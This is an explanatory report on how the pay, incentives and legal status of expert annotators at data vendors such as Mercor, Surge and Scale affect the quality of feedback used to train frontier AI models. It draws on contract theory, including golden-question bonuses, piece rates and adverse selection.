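# How the labor market for expert annotators shapes the quality of feedback used to train frontier AI models

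## Who supplies expert feedback and how they are paid

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it wide knowledge but does not make it good at answering questions. In the second, called post-training, people show the model what good answers look like and judge the answers it produces. Almost any careful reader could do much of this work for early chatbots. But the strongest recent models, known as frontier models, write about medicine, law and physics so fluently that a layperson often cannot tell a sound answer from a wrong one. Developers therefore pay doctors, lawyers, scientists, programmers and other professionals to provide this feedback.

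Expert annotators are people with professional or academic expertise who write, compare or grade model answers for money. Most of them work through data vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators and sell their work to AI developers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, reports that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

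AI developers buy expert judgment because they don't have enough of their own, which also makes it hard for them to check what they bought. Two cardiologists can submit work that looks alike even if one spent twenty minutes on a judgment and the other spent two. How vendors pay experts, how much time they allow and how they check the work therefore affect what the models learn.

### What experts produce

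The basic product is the preference comparison, in which an annotator judges which of two model answers to the same prompt is better. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investment research profile of one large vendor, reports that annotators also explain their choices.

Developers use these judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a separate model, called a reward model, on the judgments to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

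Reward models commonly rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

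Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, chance that an annotator prefers A. If the annotator picks A, the prediction was off by 0.27, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator picks B, the prediction was off by 0.73, and training narrows the gap with a correction nearly three times as strong. Training repeats this over many thousands of comparisons until the scores fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

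The formula uses only the annotator's choice, so a physician who checked a dosage against a reference has the same influence on the scores as one who skimmed both answers for thirty seconds, unless the developer filters or reweights the data beforehand.

In the second step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its starting version, because a model that moves too far can produce bad answers that score well. No one reads most of these answers. The reward model scores them in place of the annotators, so whatever the annotators got right or wrong carries over to the scores.

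Experts also write example answers from scratch. The developer trains the language model to imitate them, a method known as supervised fine-tuning. This is simpler than RLHF, but writing an answer takes an expert much longer than making a comparison.

A third product is the rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with points, for grading an answer. Suppose a physician writes one for a question about chest pain: 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, 2 for plain language, and minus 4 for suggesting a drug to which the patient has reported an allergy. An answer that tells the patient in plain language to call an ambulance but doesn't ask about other symptoms earns 7 of the 10 possible points. A language model can do this grading one criterion at a time, and the developer can use the total as the reward in training. Writing a rubric takes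 more expert time than making a comparison, but the same rubric can grade thousands of answers to the question, and a badly chosen criterion distorts all of those grades.

Some projects ask experts to write questions that the current model answers wrongly, and to supply the right answer and the reasoning behind it. Typically the platform runs each question through the model as soon as it is submitted and accepts it only if the model fails. Developers use these questions to train and test models. Writing them gets harder with each new model. The check can also accept flawed questions, because a model can be marked wrong when the question is ambiguous or the expert's answer is incorrect.

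The newest product is the simulated workplace, a copy of ordinary business software in which an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks) can practice. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that a team at Deeptune, a startup Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Experts supply the tasks, the files that go with them, and tests of whether the agent did the job properly. Some researchers expect these environments to replace part of the human feedback, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. People would then grade fewer answers one by one. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a finished tax return, and an error in that decision would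 have much the same effect as an error in a rubric.

### One task from the developer to the annotator and back

One example task is to compare two answers to the question of whether a patient on a blood thinner can take a common painkiller. Vendors differ in the details, but the task follows roughly this path.

The developer's staff choose the prompt, use a model to generate two answers, and write instructions on what makes one answer better than another. They know which model the data will train and which weakness they hope to fix. They send the material to a vendor, agree on a price and a delivery date, and may tell the vendor little about the data's purpose.

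The vendor finds people with the right credentials, often gives them a qualifying test, and posts the task on its platform with a pay rate and sometimes a time allowance. It is the only party in the chain with full information about who the annotator is, what they earn, how long the task stayed open on their screen and, if the vendor uses monitoring software, what else was on the screen.

The annotator sees the prompt, two answers, the instructions and often a timer, but may know the client only by a code name. The annotator picks an answer, writes a few lines of explanation and submits them. A reviewer, often another contractor on similar terms, then approves the submission, corrects it or sends it back. The reviewer can easily catch a missing explanation or an obvious mistake, but would have to repeat most of the annotator's work to check whether, for example, the chosen answer describes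 a drug interaction correctly.

The vendor delivers the approved work in bulk, as a file of choices and explanations, perhaps with an anonymous number for each annotator and a record of the time spent. The developer can run its own checks on this file. For example, it can look at golden questions, which are tasks with a known answer mixed in with the ordinary ones, or measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same judgment on the same item. After training, the developer also finds out whether the model as a whole improved, but it can seldom trace that result to one person's work, and the annotator seldom hears of it.

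These records don't measure effort. The closest measure is the time the vendor logs, which is the same for forty minutes of careful reading as for ten minutes of reading and a thirty-minute phone call.

### The vendors

Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruiting tool, has drawn the most attention of the large vendors. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In November 2026, Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025.

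In July 2026 Mercor had about 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $4 million a day. Foody writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models, but that figure seems to include everyone who has signed up. The contractor count is less than one percent of that figure and is the better guide to how many people do the work.

According to 茄子, Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so an annotator on $100 an hour costs the developer something like $150. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractor pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. If the forecast comes true, a smaller share of each dollar developers spend will go to annotators, either because Mercor pays them less of the price or because it sells more software and fewer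 hours of human work.

Surge AI grew without outside investors. Edwin Chen, a former engineer at Google and Meta, started it in 2020 (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and owns three-quarters of it (Moreau, 2026, *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*). *Surge AI*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that the company had about 50,000 contractors and 130 full-time employees, or nearly 400 contractors per employee. At that ratio, the company's own staff cannot read much of the work, so software and other contractors have to do most of the supervision.

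Scale AI has recruited people since 2016, first to label images and later to write and rate chatbot answers. Its Outlier platform handles much of the work on language models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a large minority stake, which some reports loosely call an acquisition, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI laboratory. Competing developers did not want a supplier so close to Meta. OpenAI and Google, for which Scale had done a lot of work, cut their ties, according to Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*.

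Much of that business went to rivals, including Handshake. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes it as a 12-year-old startup that began as a job site for college graduates. Its advantage is that it already had a pool of graduates to recruit from. TBPN Digest's *Handshake CEO Garrett Lord* (2025), a summary of an interview with the chief executive, puts that pool at 500,000 people with PhDs and 3 million master's students, and says six frontier laboratories are customers. Like Mercor's five million, these figures count the people the company can reach and are a poor guide to how many work on a given day.

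Turing, Invisible and micro1 are smaller vendors of the same general kind. Snorkel AI, another supplier of training data, raised $350 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

Revenue figures for these companies come from leaks, interviews and outside estimates, and they measure different things.

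| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | 茄子 |
| Mercor | $2 billion | Annualized, June 2026 | 茄子 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Annualized, 2024 | Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Moreau |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | SiliconANGLE |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion | Annualized, 2026 | Hornstein and Weinberg |
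| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | Sacra |
| micro1 | $300 million | Annualized, April 2026 | Sacra |
| Invisible | $134 million | 2024 | Sacra |

An annualized figure scales a short recent period up to a year, so it makes a company look better if a large project was running at the time. Mercor's and Handshake's figures are also gross, meaning they include the money the vendor passes on to annotators. The Surge figure for 2025 comes from a little-known outlet and deserves less trust than the others.

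Developers also have their own annotators. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelance marketplace Upwork after screening them itself. Elon Musk's company xAI employed its annotators directly as "AI tutors". In September 2025 it laid off about 500 generalist tutors and announced a tenfold expansion of its specialist tutors. A developer that employs annotators directly can talk to them, train them and watch their work over months without relying on a vendor's reports, but it still cannot see how hard someone thought about a particular answer.

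### Forms of pay

Vendors pay annotators in four main ways. The simplest is an hourly wage for logged time. The second is an hourly wage with a cap on the paid minutes for each task. The third is a piece rate, a fixed payment for each completed task. The fourth is payment only for work that a reviewer approves, which a vendor can combine with any of the other three. This is a simple form of performance-based payment, in which the payment or a bonus depends on the measured quality of the work.

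The table uses a hypothetical task for which a vendor budgets one hour and $40. It shows the payment for the task, with the hourly equivalent in brackets.

| Form of pay | Takes 30 minutes | Takes 60 minutes | Takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | $20 ($40) | $40 ($40) | $60 ($40) |
| Hourly, capped at 60 minutes | $20 ($40) | $40 ($40) | $40 ($27) |
| Piece rate | $40 ($80) | $40 ($40) | $40 ($27) |
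| Piece rate, on approval only | $40 ($80) or nothing | $40 ($40) or nothing | $40 ($27) or nothing |

An annotator on a plain hourly wage loses no pay by checking one more reference. The vendor pays for that time, and for the time of people who dawdle, which is presumably why so many vendors cap paid time or monitor annotators. Under a cap, extra care is paid only until the annotator reaches the limit. Under a piece rate, extra time is always unpaid, and someone who finishes a task in half the time doubles their hourly earnings.

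Paying annotators on approval gives them a reason to care about quality, but only the quality a reviewer can detect. It also moves risk onto them. If reviewers approve 80% of an annotator's work, a $40 task earns $32 on average, and a run of rejections, even mistaken ones, can leave the annotator unpaid for several days' work.

Annotators are not always paid in the form advertised. Former annotator Steve McKinney sued Scale, alleging that Outlier promised recruits $25 to $40 an hour, then used software to reduce or refuse payment for work that ran past a time limit (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). If this is true, people who believed they had an hourly wage were working under a cap. Scale disputed the claims.

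### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Advertised rates differ by a factor of twenty. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025) reports that Data Annotation Tech, the subsidiary through which Surge pays its contractors, advertised a starting wage of $20 an hour in mid-2025. Handshake's chief executive gave a range of $60 to $100 an hour at about the same time. By October 2026, PYMNTS reports, recruiters were advertising up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys. These rates follow roughly the same order as what these people could charge elsewhere, as one would expect, since a vendor that wants a practicing lawyer has to compete with the lawyer's clients.

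Annotators' actual earnings are harder to establish. An advertised hourly rate doesn't show how many paid hours an annotator will get, or whether some of their time will go unpaid, as when they work past a cap or a reviewer rejects their work. The highest rates are also for narrow specialties, in which a project may need only a few people.

Mercor's figures for July 2026 show a payout of $4 million a day among 30,000 contractors, or about $133 each, which is 80 minutes of work at $100 an hour. The payout looks plausible, because two-thirds of Mercor's annualized revenue for June comes to about $3.7 million a day and the company was growing fast. Some of the contractors presumably worked full days while others did nothing, and many earned less than $100 an hour. But if all of them had worked eight hours at $100, Mercor would have paid out $24 million a day. For most annotators, the work seems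 either to be a side income or to pay much less than the rates advertised for lawyers and physicists.

### Why experts take the work and why it is irregular

Many experts judge annotation pay against the other work open to them. Handshake's chief executive compared the company's rate of $60 to $100 an hour with the $23 that a graduate student earns as a teaching assistant. This is a recruiter's comparison, and it leaves out that a teaching post lasts for a term, but the difference is still large. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton, England, who in December 2024 was about to begin a PhD in literature and was looking for extra money when he saw an advertisement for Outlier. Annotators can work from home and, at least in principle, choose their hours, which suits students, parents and professionals with another job.

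The tasks can be close to the experts' usual work. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) lists reviewing AI-generated work, evaluating a model's responses and demonstrating how they approach a problem. Malone also raises the worry that these experts are training their own replacements.

The vendors depend on very few buyers. Model developers brought in about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Sacra attributes Surge's growth mainly to about a dozen laboratories, and Handshake had six laboratories as customers in 2025. A developer typically wants a lot of one kind of data for a few weeks, until it has fixed a weakness or moved on to another model, and then wants something else. With only a handful of customers, a vendor cannot fully even out these changes in demand, so it passes most of them on to the annotators, who are contractors it does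 not have to pay between projects.

A break between a vendor and a buyer has the same effect on a larger scale. When OpenAI and Google left Scale in 2025, they took their projects with them. Handshake's chief executive said in June of that year that the company had more than tripled in a month. In March 2026 a data breach at Mercor led Meta to suspend its work with the company, and that work had not resumed as of July. Demand for expert work continued in both cases, but an annotator who had qualified for a project with one vendor had to apply to another, pass its tests and wait.

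Irregular demand can lower the quality of feedback. Annotators who do not know whether they will have work next week have a reason to finish as many tasks as they can while a project lasts, and a vendor that has to hire several hundred specialists within days has little time to find out who is careful. Mercor hopes to depend less on the laboratories and forecasts that they will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

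### Lawsuits over contractor status and wages

Annotators have sued Scale, Surge and Mercor, arguing mainly that the companies misclassify them as independent contractors when they are legally employees entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks. The McKinney case against Scale, from December 2024, has gone furthest. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases, reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved a $12.5 million settlement. It covers people who did this work for Scale, for the related company Smart Ecosystem or through the staffing firm HireArt while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Scale did not admit liability. In May 2025 another former worker, Chloe Agape, sued Scale and HireArt for wage theft, on the same day that the federal Department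 of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale, according to Gazetteer SF. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that an annotator brought a proposed class action against Surge in a California court later that month. White v. Mercor dates from May 2026. Morse's *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026) reports that in June Mercor asked the federal judge in Texas to move the case out of open court and into arbitration.

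California's test for contractor status gives vendors that want to keep annotators as contractors a legal reason to supervise them less, which bears directly on the quality of the work. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, the first of which is that the worker is free from its control and direction. McKinney's evidence of control included screenshots of annotators' computers and pay cuts for tasks that ran long. The more closely a vendor directs and monitors its annotators, the weaker its case that they are independent. A vendor that wants to supervise them properly may therefore have to employ them, with the wages and benefits that follow.

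## What contract theory predicts when quality is hard to observe

A vendor that limits its control over annotators for legal reasons has to rely mainly on pay to get careful work. Economists study this kind of problem in contract theory, where one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work that the principal cannot fully observe. The agent may then put in less effort and leave the principal with worse work, a problem economists call moral hazard.

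*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a principal-agent model of preference comparisons, in which the AI developer is the principal and an annotator is the agent. A vendor paying its own contractors is in much the same position as the developer.

### The principal-agent model of annotation

The annotator chooses a level of care, θ, between 0 and 1, which the developer cannot see. On each comparison the annotator judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise guesses, as if by flipping a coin. If a careful annotator would pick answer A with probability p, this one picks it with probability

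P(picks A) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

If two answers have reward scores of 2 and 1, careful annotators prefer the first 73% of the time. If only 60% of comparisons are made carefully and the rest are coin flips (θ = 0.6), that share drops to 64%. A reward model trained on those choices would still rank the answers correctly, but it would put the gap between their scores at about 0.57 instead of 1. Annotators who save effort by always picking the longer answer could do more damage than those who guess, but the coin-flip model doesn't include them.

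Each side has a simple aim. If w is the payment for a batch of comparisons, the payoffs are

Annotator: u(w) − c(θ)

Developer: V(θ) − w

Here u(w) is how much the annotator values the money, c(θ) is the effort that care takes, and V(θ) is what careful data is worth to the developer. The developer announces a rule that ties payment to the results of n checked items, and the annotator then decides how careful to be.

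The rule has to satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint requires that the annotator expect at least as much from the job as from the best alternative, such as working for another vendor. The incentive constraint requires that the level of θ the developer wants also be the best level for the annotator under the rule, because the annotator chooses θ.

In the ideal case, the developer can observe θ, and the incentive constraint disappears. The developer specifies a level of care and pays just enough to make the job worth taking. That level may well be below 100%, since the last few percent of care can require more additional pay than they are worth to the developer. Economists call this outcome the first-best. The shortfall of a real payment rule is how far the developer's payoff falls below the first-best payoff.

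### A worked example of a pass/fail bonus

Suppose a vendor mixes 20 golden questions into a batch and pays a $25 bonus to anyone who gets at least 16 right. A careful annotator gets 95% of these questions right, and one who guesses gets 50%. The annotator would need at least $20 to make full care over the whole batch worth the effort, and proportionately less for partial care. The annotator knows the pass mark but cannot tell which questions are golden.

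| Level of care | Expected accuracy | Chance of passing | Expected bonus | Cost of effort | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.006 | $0.15 | $0 | $0.15 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.32 | $7.99 | $10 | −$2.01 |
| 85% | 88.25% | 0.92 | $23.08 | $17 | $6.08 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.997 | $24.94 | $20 | $4.94 |

The annotator's net payoff is highest, at about $6.15, with about 88% care. Full care would cost another $2.40 of effort and add only about $1.18 to the expected bonus. The bonus therefore induces most, but not all, of the care the vendor wanted.

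Half care is worse for the annotator than no care, because it costs $10 and usually fails. Weaker experts face the same problem even with full care. Someone who gets only 75% of the golden questions right with full care passes about 41% of the time. That chance of passing is worth about $10, but full care costs $20, so this person does better by guessing through the whole batch, even though the vendor might have been glad of their honest effort.

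The vendor could raise the pass mark to 18. Full care then becomes the annotator's best choice, with a net payoff of $3.11. But a fully careful annotator now fails about one time in thirteen through bad luck, and someone who relies on the income may want higher pay to accept that risk.

### Binary and linear contracts

The bonus in this example is a binary contract, which pays one of two amounts. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to measured quality, for instance by a fixed sum for each golden question answered correctly.

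In the example, full care raises the expected number of correct answers from 10 to 19 and costs $20, so any payment above $2.22 per correct answer makes full care worthwhile. Because the linear contract has no pass mark, the reward for further care doesn't stop at a particular score. But an annotator who guesses is also paid for about ten correct answers. Unless the vendor lowers base pay to compensate, the linear contract costs it over $42 a batch, compared with less than $25 for the bonus.

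Liu and colleagues' main theoretical result is how fast the shortfall shrinks as the number of checked items, n, grows. Under a binary contract, which pays a pass/fail bonus, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Under a linear contract it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they prove that no payment rule can improve on that rate. Raising the number of checked items from 20 to 40 halves the shortfall under a linear contract, while a binary contract needs about 59. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes 200 items under a linear contract and about 900 under a binary one. These figures are rough because the rates hold for large n and ignore constant factors.

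A longer pass/fail test separates careful from careless people very quickly, but it performs less well than this suggests because annotators respond to it. A companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), explains that a longer test makes any given margin above the pass mark safer, so the annotator can work with a thinner margin. The developer can raise the pass mark to maintain the level of care it wants, but the annotator still works close to the mark, sometimes fails, and has to be paid for bearing that risk. The shortfall is essentially the cost of this compensation. Linear pay spreads the risk over all n items, and the variance of an average falls as 1/n.

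This makes risk aversion the assumption that matters most. An annotator is risk-averse if a certain $20 is worth more to them than an even chance of $40 or nothing. If annotators cared only about average pay, the right linear contract would reach the ideal with a single checked item, and the shortfall would be zero. (The annotator in the worked example does care only about average pay. This keeps the arithmetic simple, and it shows that a badly placed pass mark can reduce effort even without risk aversion.)

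The other assumptions are more technical. Each increase in care is at least as burdensome to the annotator as the last, and no more valuable to the developer. Pay has upper and lower limits that are far enough apart to reward any level of care. The checked items are independent draws, and the ideal level of care lies between none and full.

This model also treats care as continuous, so an annotator can choose 88% as easily as 100%, and the ranking of the two contracts depends on that assumption. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) studies agents who choose from a fixed list of actions and finds the reverse ranking. Binary contracts approach the ideal exponentially fast as data increases, and linear contracts do much worse. The pass mark in a binary contract has to be lenient, because with plenty of data the main waste comes from failing people who did the work.

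In the worked example, the lenient pass mark of 16 would work almost perfectly if the annotator could only choose between full care and guessing. A careful annotator would nearly always pass, and full care would earn $4.94, compared with $0.15 for guessing.

Which version fits annotation probably depends on the annotator's decision. How closely to read two long answers is a matter of degree, so the argument for linear pay applies. Whether to open the patient's file at all, or to do the work oneself rather than hand it to a friend, is closer to a yes-or-no choice, for which a pass/fail check may be enough. Frick and colleagues also caution that a rate of convergence cannot determine which contract is better at a particular sample size, and a vendor with 20 golden questions is far from the large-sample limit.

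### How much each check reveals

The quality of the checks matters as well as their number. In Liu and colleagues' model, the chance that an annotator's choice matches the reference answer is (1 + kθ)/2. The number k is close to 1 when careful people nearly always agree with the reference answer and close to 0 when they split evenly. In the worked example it is 0.9. The information that each checked item carries about care is

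k² / (1 − k²θ²)

and the shortfall depends on n multiplied by this figure. At 90% care, a golden question that careful annotators get right 95% of the time carries about 57 times as much information as one on which they match the reference 60% of the time.

That is a problem for expert work because developers tend to hire experts for questions on which competent people may differ. Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of four public preference datasets, a checker would have to inspect between 100 and 500 comparisons to judge one annotator reliably. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have hired them to annotate instead, and that it would still need a way to check the checkers. They propose instead showing annotators some comparisons twice to see whether their answers match.

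When no reference answer exists, a developer can also tie an annotator's pay to what other annotators say. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such schemes, known as peer prediction, as a way to elicit honest subjective judgments. The survey also notes that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that the platform's contracting process may have selected an unusual group.

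### Annotators who can submit an AI's answer

The coin-flip model assumes that a careless annotator is right half the time, but one who pastes the question into a chatbot may do far better with almost no effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies annotators who have an AI assistant and decide how hard to check its output.

Suppose checking one AI answer properly costs an annotator $2 of effort and catches any mistake. If the AI is wrong on 10% of tasks, checking raises the chance of a correct submission by ten percentage points, so the payment for a correct answer must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks, the payment must be at least $200. Building on earlier work by Bastani and Cachon, Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on correctness, however elaborate, the payment needed to sustain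 effort rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their proof covers golden questions drawn from the ordinary tasks and pay for agreeing with other annotators.

One way to motivate annotators to check an AI's answers is to plant tasks on which the answer is deliberately wrong and pay a bonus for correcting it. If one task in ten is planted and the bonus is $20, checking earns an annotator an average of $2 per task, however good the AI is on the other tasks, and the payer's expected cost is about the same. The planted mistakes have to look like natural ones, or annotators will check only the planted tasks.

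The scheme works best when the payer supplies the assistant, because the payer can then tamper with its answers. If annotators secretly use their own chatbots, the vendor can only look for questions that chatbots get wrong, which skews the mix of tasks.

This makes golden questions harder to choose. Liu and colleagues recommend questions that have near-certain answers and look like the ordinary tasks, and they find them by picking the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. An experiment on Prolific suggests that such questions are good at catching people who guess. They are likely to be poor at catching people who copy from an AI, because an AI can already answer them well.

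### Piece rates and the unmeasured part of the job

So far the number of tasks has been fixed, and the annotator has chosen only how careful to be. Under a piece rate, the annotator also chooses how many tasks to finish, which the vendor can count exactly. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes jobs in which the employer can measure some parts of the work but not others. Its leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

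Applied to annotation, the measured part is the number of finished tasks and the unmeasured part is care. The best payment for each additional unit of the measured part is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the payer of one more finished task, and B₂ is the value of a little more care. The C terms describe the curvature of the annotator's effort cost, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care the annotator gives up to finish one more task. In the denominator, r is the annotator's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring output. A vendor can count tasks with practically no error, so σ² is close to zero, the denominator is close to 1, and only the numerator matters.

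Suppose one more comparison is worth $10 to the developer, but the annotator finds time for it by skimping on the others, which costs the developer $7. The best piece rate is then the difference, $3. If the skimping costs more than $10, the difference is negative, and the vendor should not pay by the task at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger version for jobs where the work is worthless without the unmeasured part. The best contract for these jobs is a fixed wage with no performance pay, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They also note that piece rates are fairly rare in factories, and that employers who use them often monitor quality closely.

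The proof assumes that people will do some work for its own sake. Under a fixed wage, such a worker puts in a comfortable amount of effort and is willing to divide it among tasks as the employer asks. This assumption may be reasonable for a salaried physician who takes pride in the work, but it is less obviously so for a contractor who knows the client only by a code name. Someone who works only when pay depends on effort would put in none under a fixed wage.

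Unlike a strictly fixed wage, an hourly wage rewards logged time, which is measurable, so the theory predicts that annotators will prolong tasks as well as avoid rushing them.

The same reasoning applies to golden questions if annotators can recognize them. Liu and colleagues model the annotator as taking the same level of care across the whole batch. An annotator who can spot the golden questions will put the effort there and skim the rest. A reviewer who looks mainly for long, well-formatted explanations may get them attached to hasty judgments.

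Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weaker ones. A vendor could pay some chemists per correct answer on problems with a single numerical solution, and pay others by the hour to judge research proposals. A chemist who did both, with a bonus for correct answers, would pay less attention to the proposals.

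Holmström and Milgrom's multitask theory has mixed implications for whether to employ annotators or contract with them. It favors employment and weak performance pay when output is hard to measure. "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991) cites evidence that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. This would favor bringing expert annotators in-house, and xAI's expansion of its specialist tutors in 2025 is consistent with that, though it is only one case. But the theory also predicts stronger performance pay for people who work at home, where an employer cannot easily stop them from doing other things. Screen-monitoring software partly replaces that control but creates some legal risk for the vendor.

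### Adverse selection among vendors and experts

Moral hazard concerns what people do once they have the job. Before that, a buyer who cannot tell good suppliers from bad ones tends to attract the bad ones, a problem called adverse selection. The classic account, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), takes used cars as its example. Sellers know whether their car is sound and buyers do not, so all cars of a given kind sell at one price. That price is too low for the owners of sound cars, who keep them. The average quality on offer falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

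Akerlof's numerical example also applies to data vendors. Suppose vendors spend anywhere from $0 to $200 to supply an hour of expert work, depending on how well they recruit and supervise, and every amount in that range is equally common. Suppose also that the work is worth one and a half times what the vendor spent. If developers could see the quality, every vendor could sell at a profit.

Now suppose the developers cannot see quality and offer $150 an hour. Every vendor that spends less than $150 accepts, and these vendors spend $75 on average. The developers receive work worth about $112. If they cut the offer to $112, the best remaining vendors leave and the average value drops to $84. The process continues until nobody trades.

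The actual market has grown quickly, so this extreme case does not describe it. It may have grown because developers can judge quality well enough, or because expert feedback is worth so much to them that they will buy it without knowing its quality. In the example, if the work is worth more than twice what the vendor spends, developers can pay $200 and still gain overall, and every vendor sells, including the worst. Growth in vendors' revenue is therefore weak evidence that the data is good.

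The same problem arises when a vendor recruits. If it pays every physician $100 an hour and cannot tell who is careful, the physicians most attracted to the offer are those with poor alternatives, and people who only pretend to be physicians find it even more attractive. Raising the rate brings in better candidates without driving away the worse ones, so higher pay is likely to help most when the vendor also screens. But outside earnings are an imperfect guide to quality, since a retired specialist or a parent at home may have few alternatives and be excellent at the work.

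Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licenses, all of which exist in this market in some form. A medical license shows that an annotator once reached a certain level of knowledge, but not how long they spent on a given comparison. A vendor's promise to redo bad work helps only if the developer notices that the work is bad.

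Reputation may be the strongest of these protections. A brand name lets customers retaliate by buying elsewhere, and a vendor with six to a dozen large customers would be badly hurt if several left. Customers did leave Scale over a conflict of interest, and Meta suspended work with Mercor over a data breach, but both problems are much easier to see than careless grading.

Akerlof also describes merchants, whose important skill is telling good merchandise from bad, and who can earn the difference between what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept. This is the best economic case for data vendors. Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue after direct costs. If it can pick out careful experts, part of that margin pays for a service that developers would find hard to do themselves.

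### Predictions that can be tested

Several of these predictions concern behavior that an experimenter or a vendor could observe.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Annotators facing a pass/fail bonus aim just above the pass mark | Accuracy stays the same when a vendor lowers a pass mark that annotators know |
| Piece rates increase output and reduce unmeasured care | Independent re-grading finds equal quality under piece rates and hourly pay |
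| Annotators save their care for checks they recognize | Accuracy is equal on obvious and disguised golden questions |
| Copying from AI becomes more common as models improve | Annotators correct planted AI mistakes as often as before |
| Raising pay without screening attracts better applicants but does not make a given person more careful | The same people work more carefully after an unconditional raise |

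Payment experiments can test the second and fifth predictions most directly, because a researcher can assign pay at random. The convergence rates are harder to test because the shortfall is the gap between a developer's actual payoff and the payoff it would get if care were visible, and nobody can observe the second payoff. The rates are also of little use for rubrics or written answers, since Liu and colleagues present their theory as a benchmark for pairwise comparisons only.

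Results from tests on ordinary crowd workers may not carry over to experts either. The models treat skill as a fixed number, such as the 95% accuracy in the worked example, and let only care vary. If an annotator does not know the pharmacology, a bonus for care will not produce the right answer, and a payment experiment would find no effect even if the incentive theory were correct.

### Repeated work and the threat of removal

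The largest omission is probably time. In the models of Liu and colleagues, an annotator completes one batch, is paid and leaves. Real annotators hope for more work, and vendors can remove them from a project. Frick and colleagues note that economists sometimes treat a flat wage with the threat of dismissal as a binary contract. On that view, an annotator paid by the hour also faces a pass/fail test, and the bonus for passing is the value of keeping the job.

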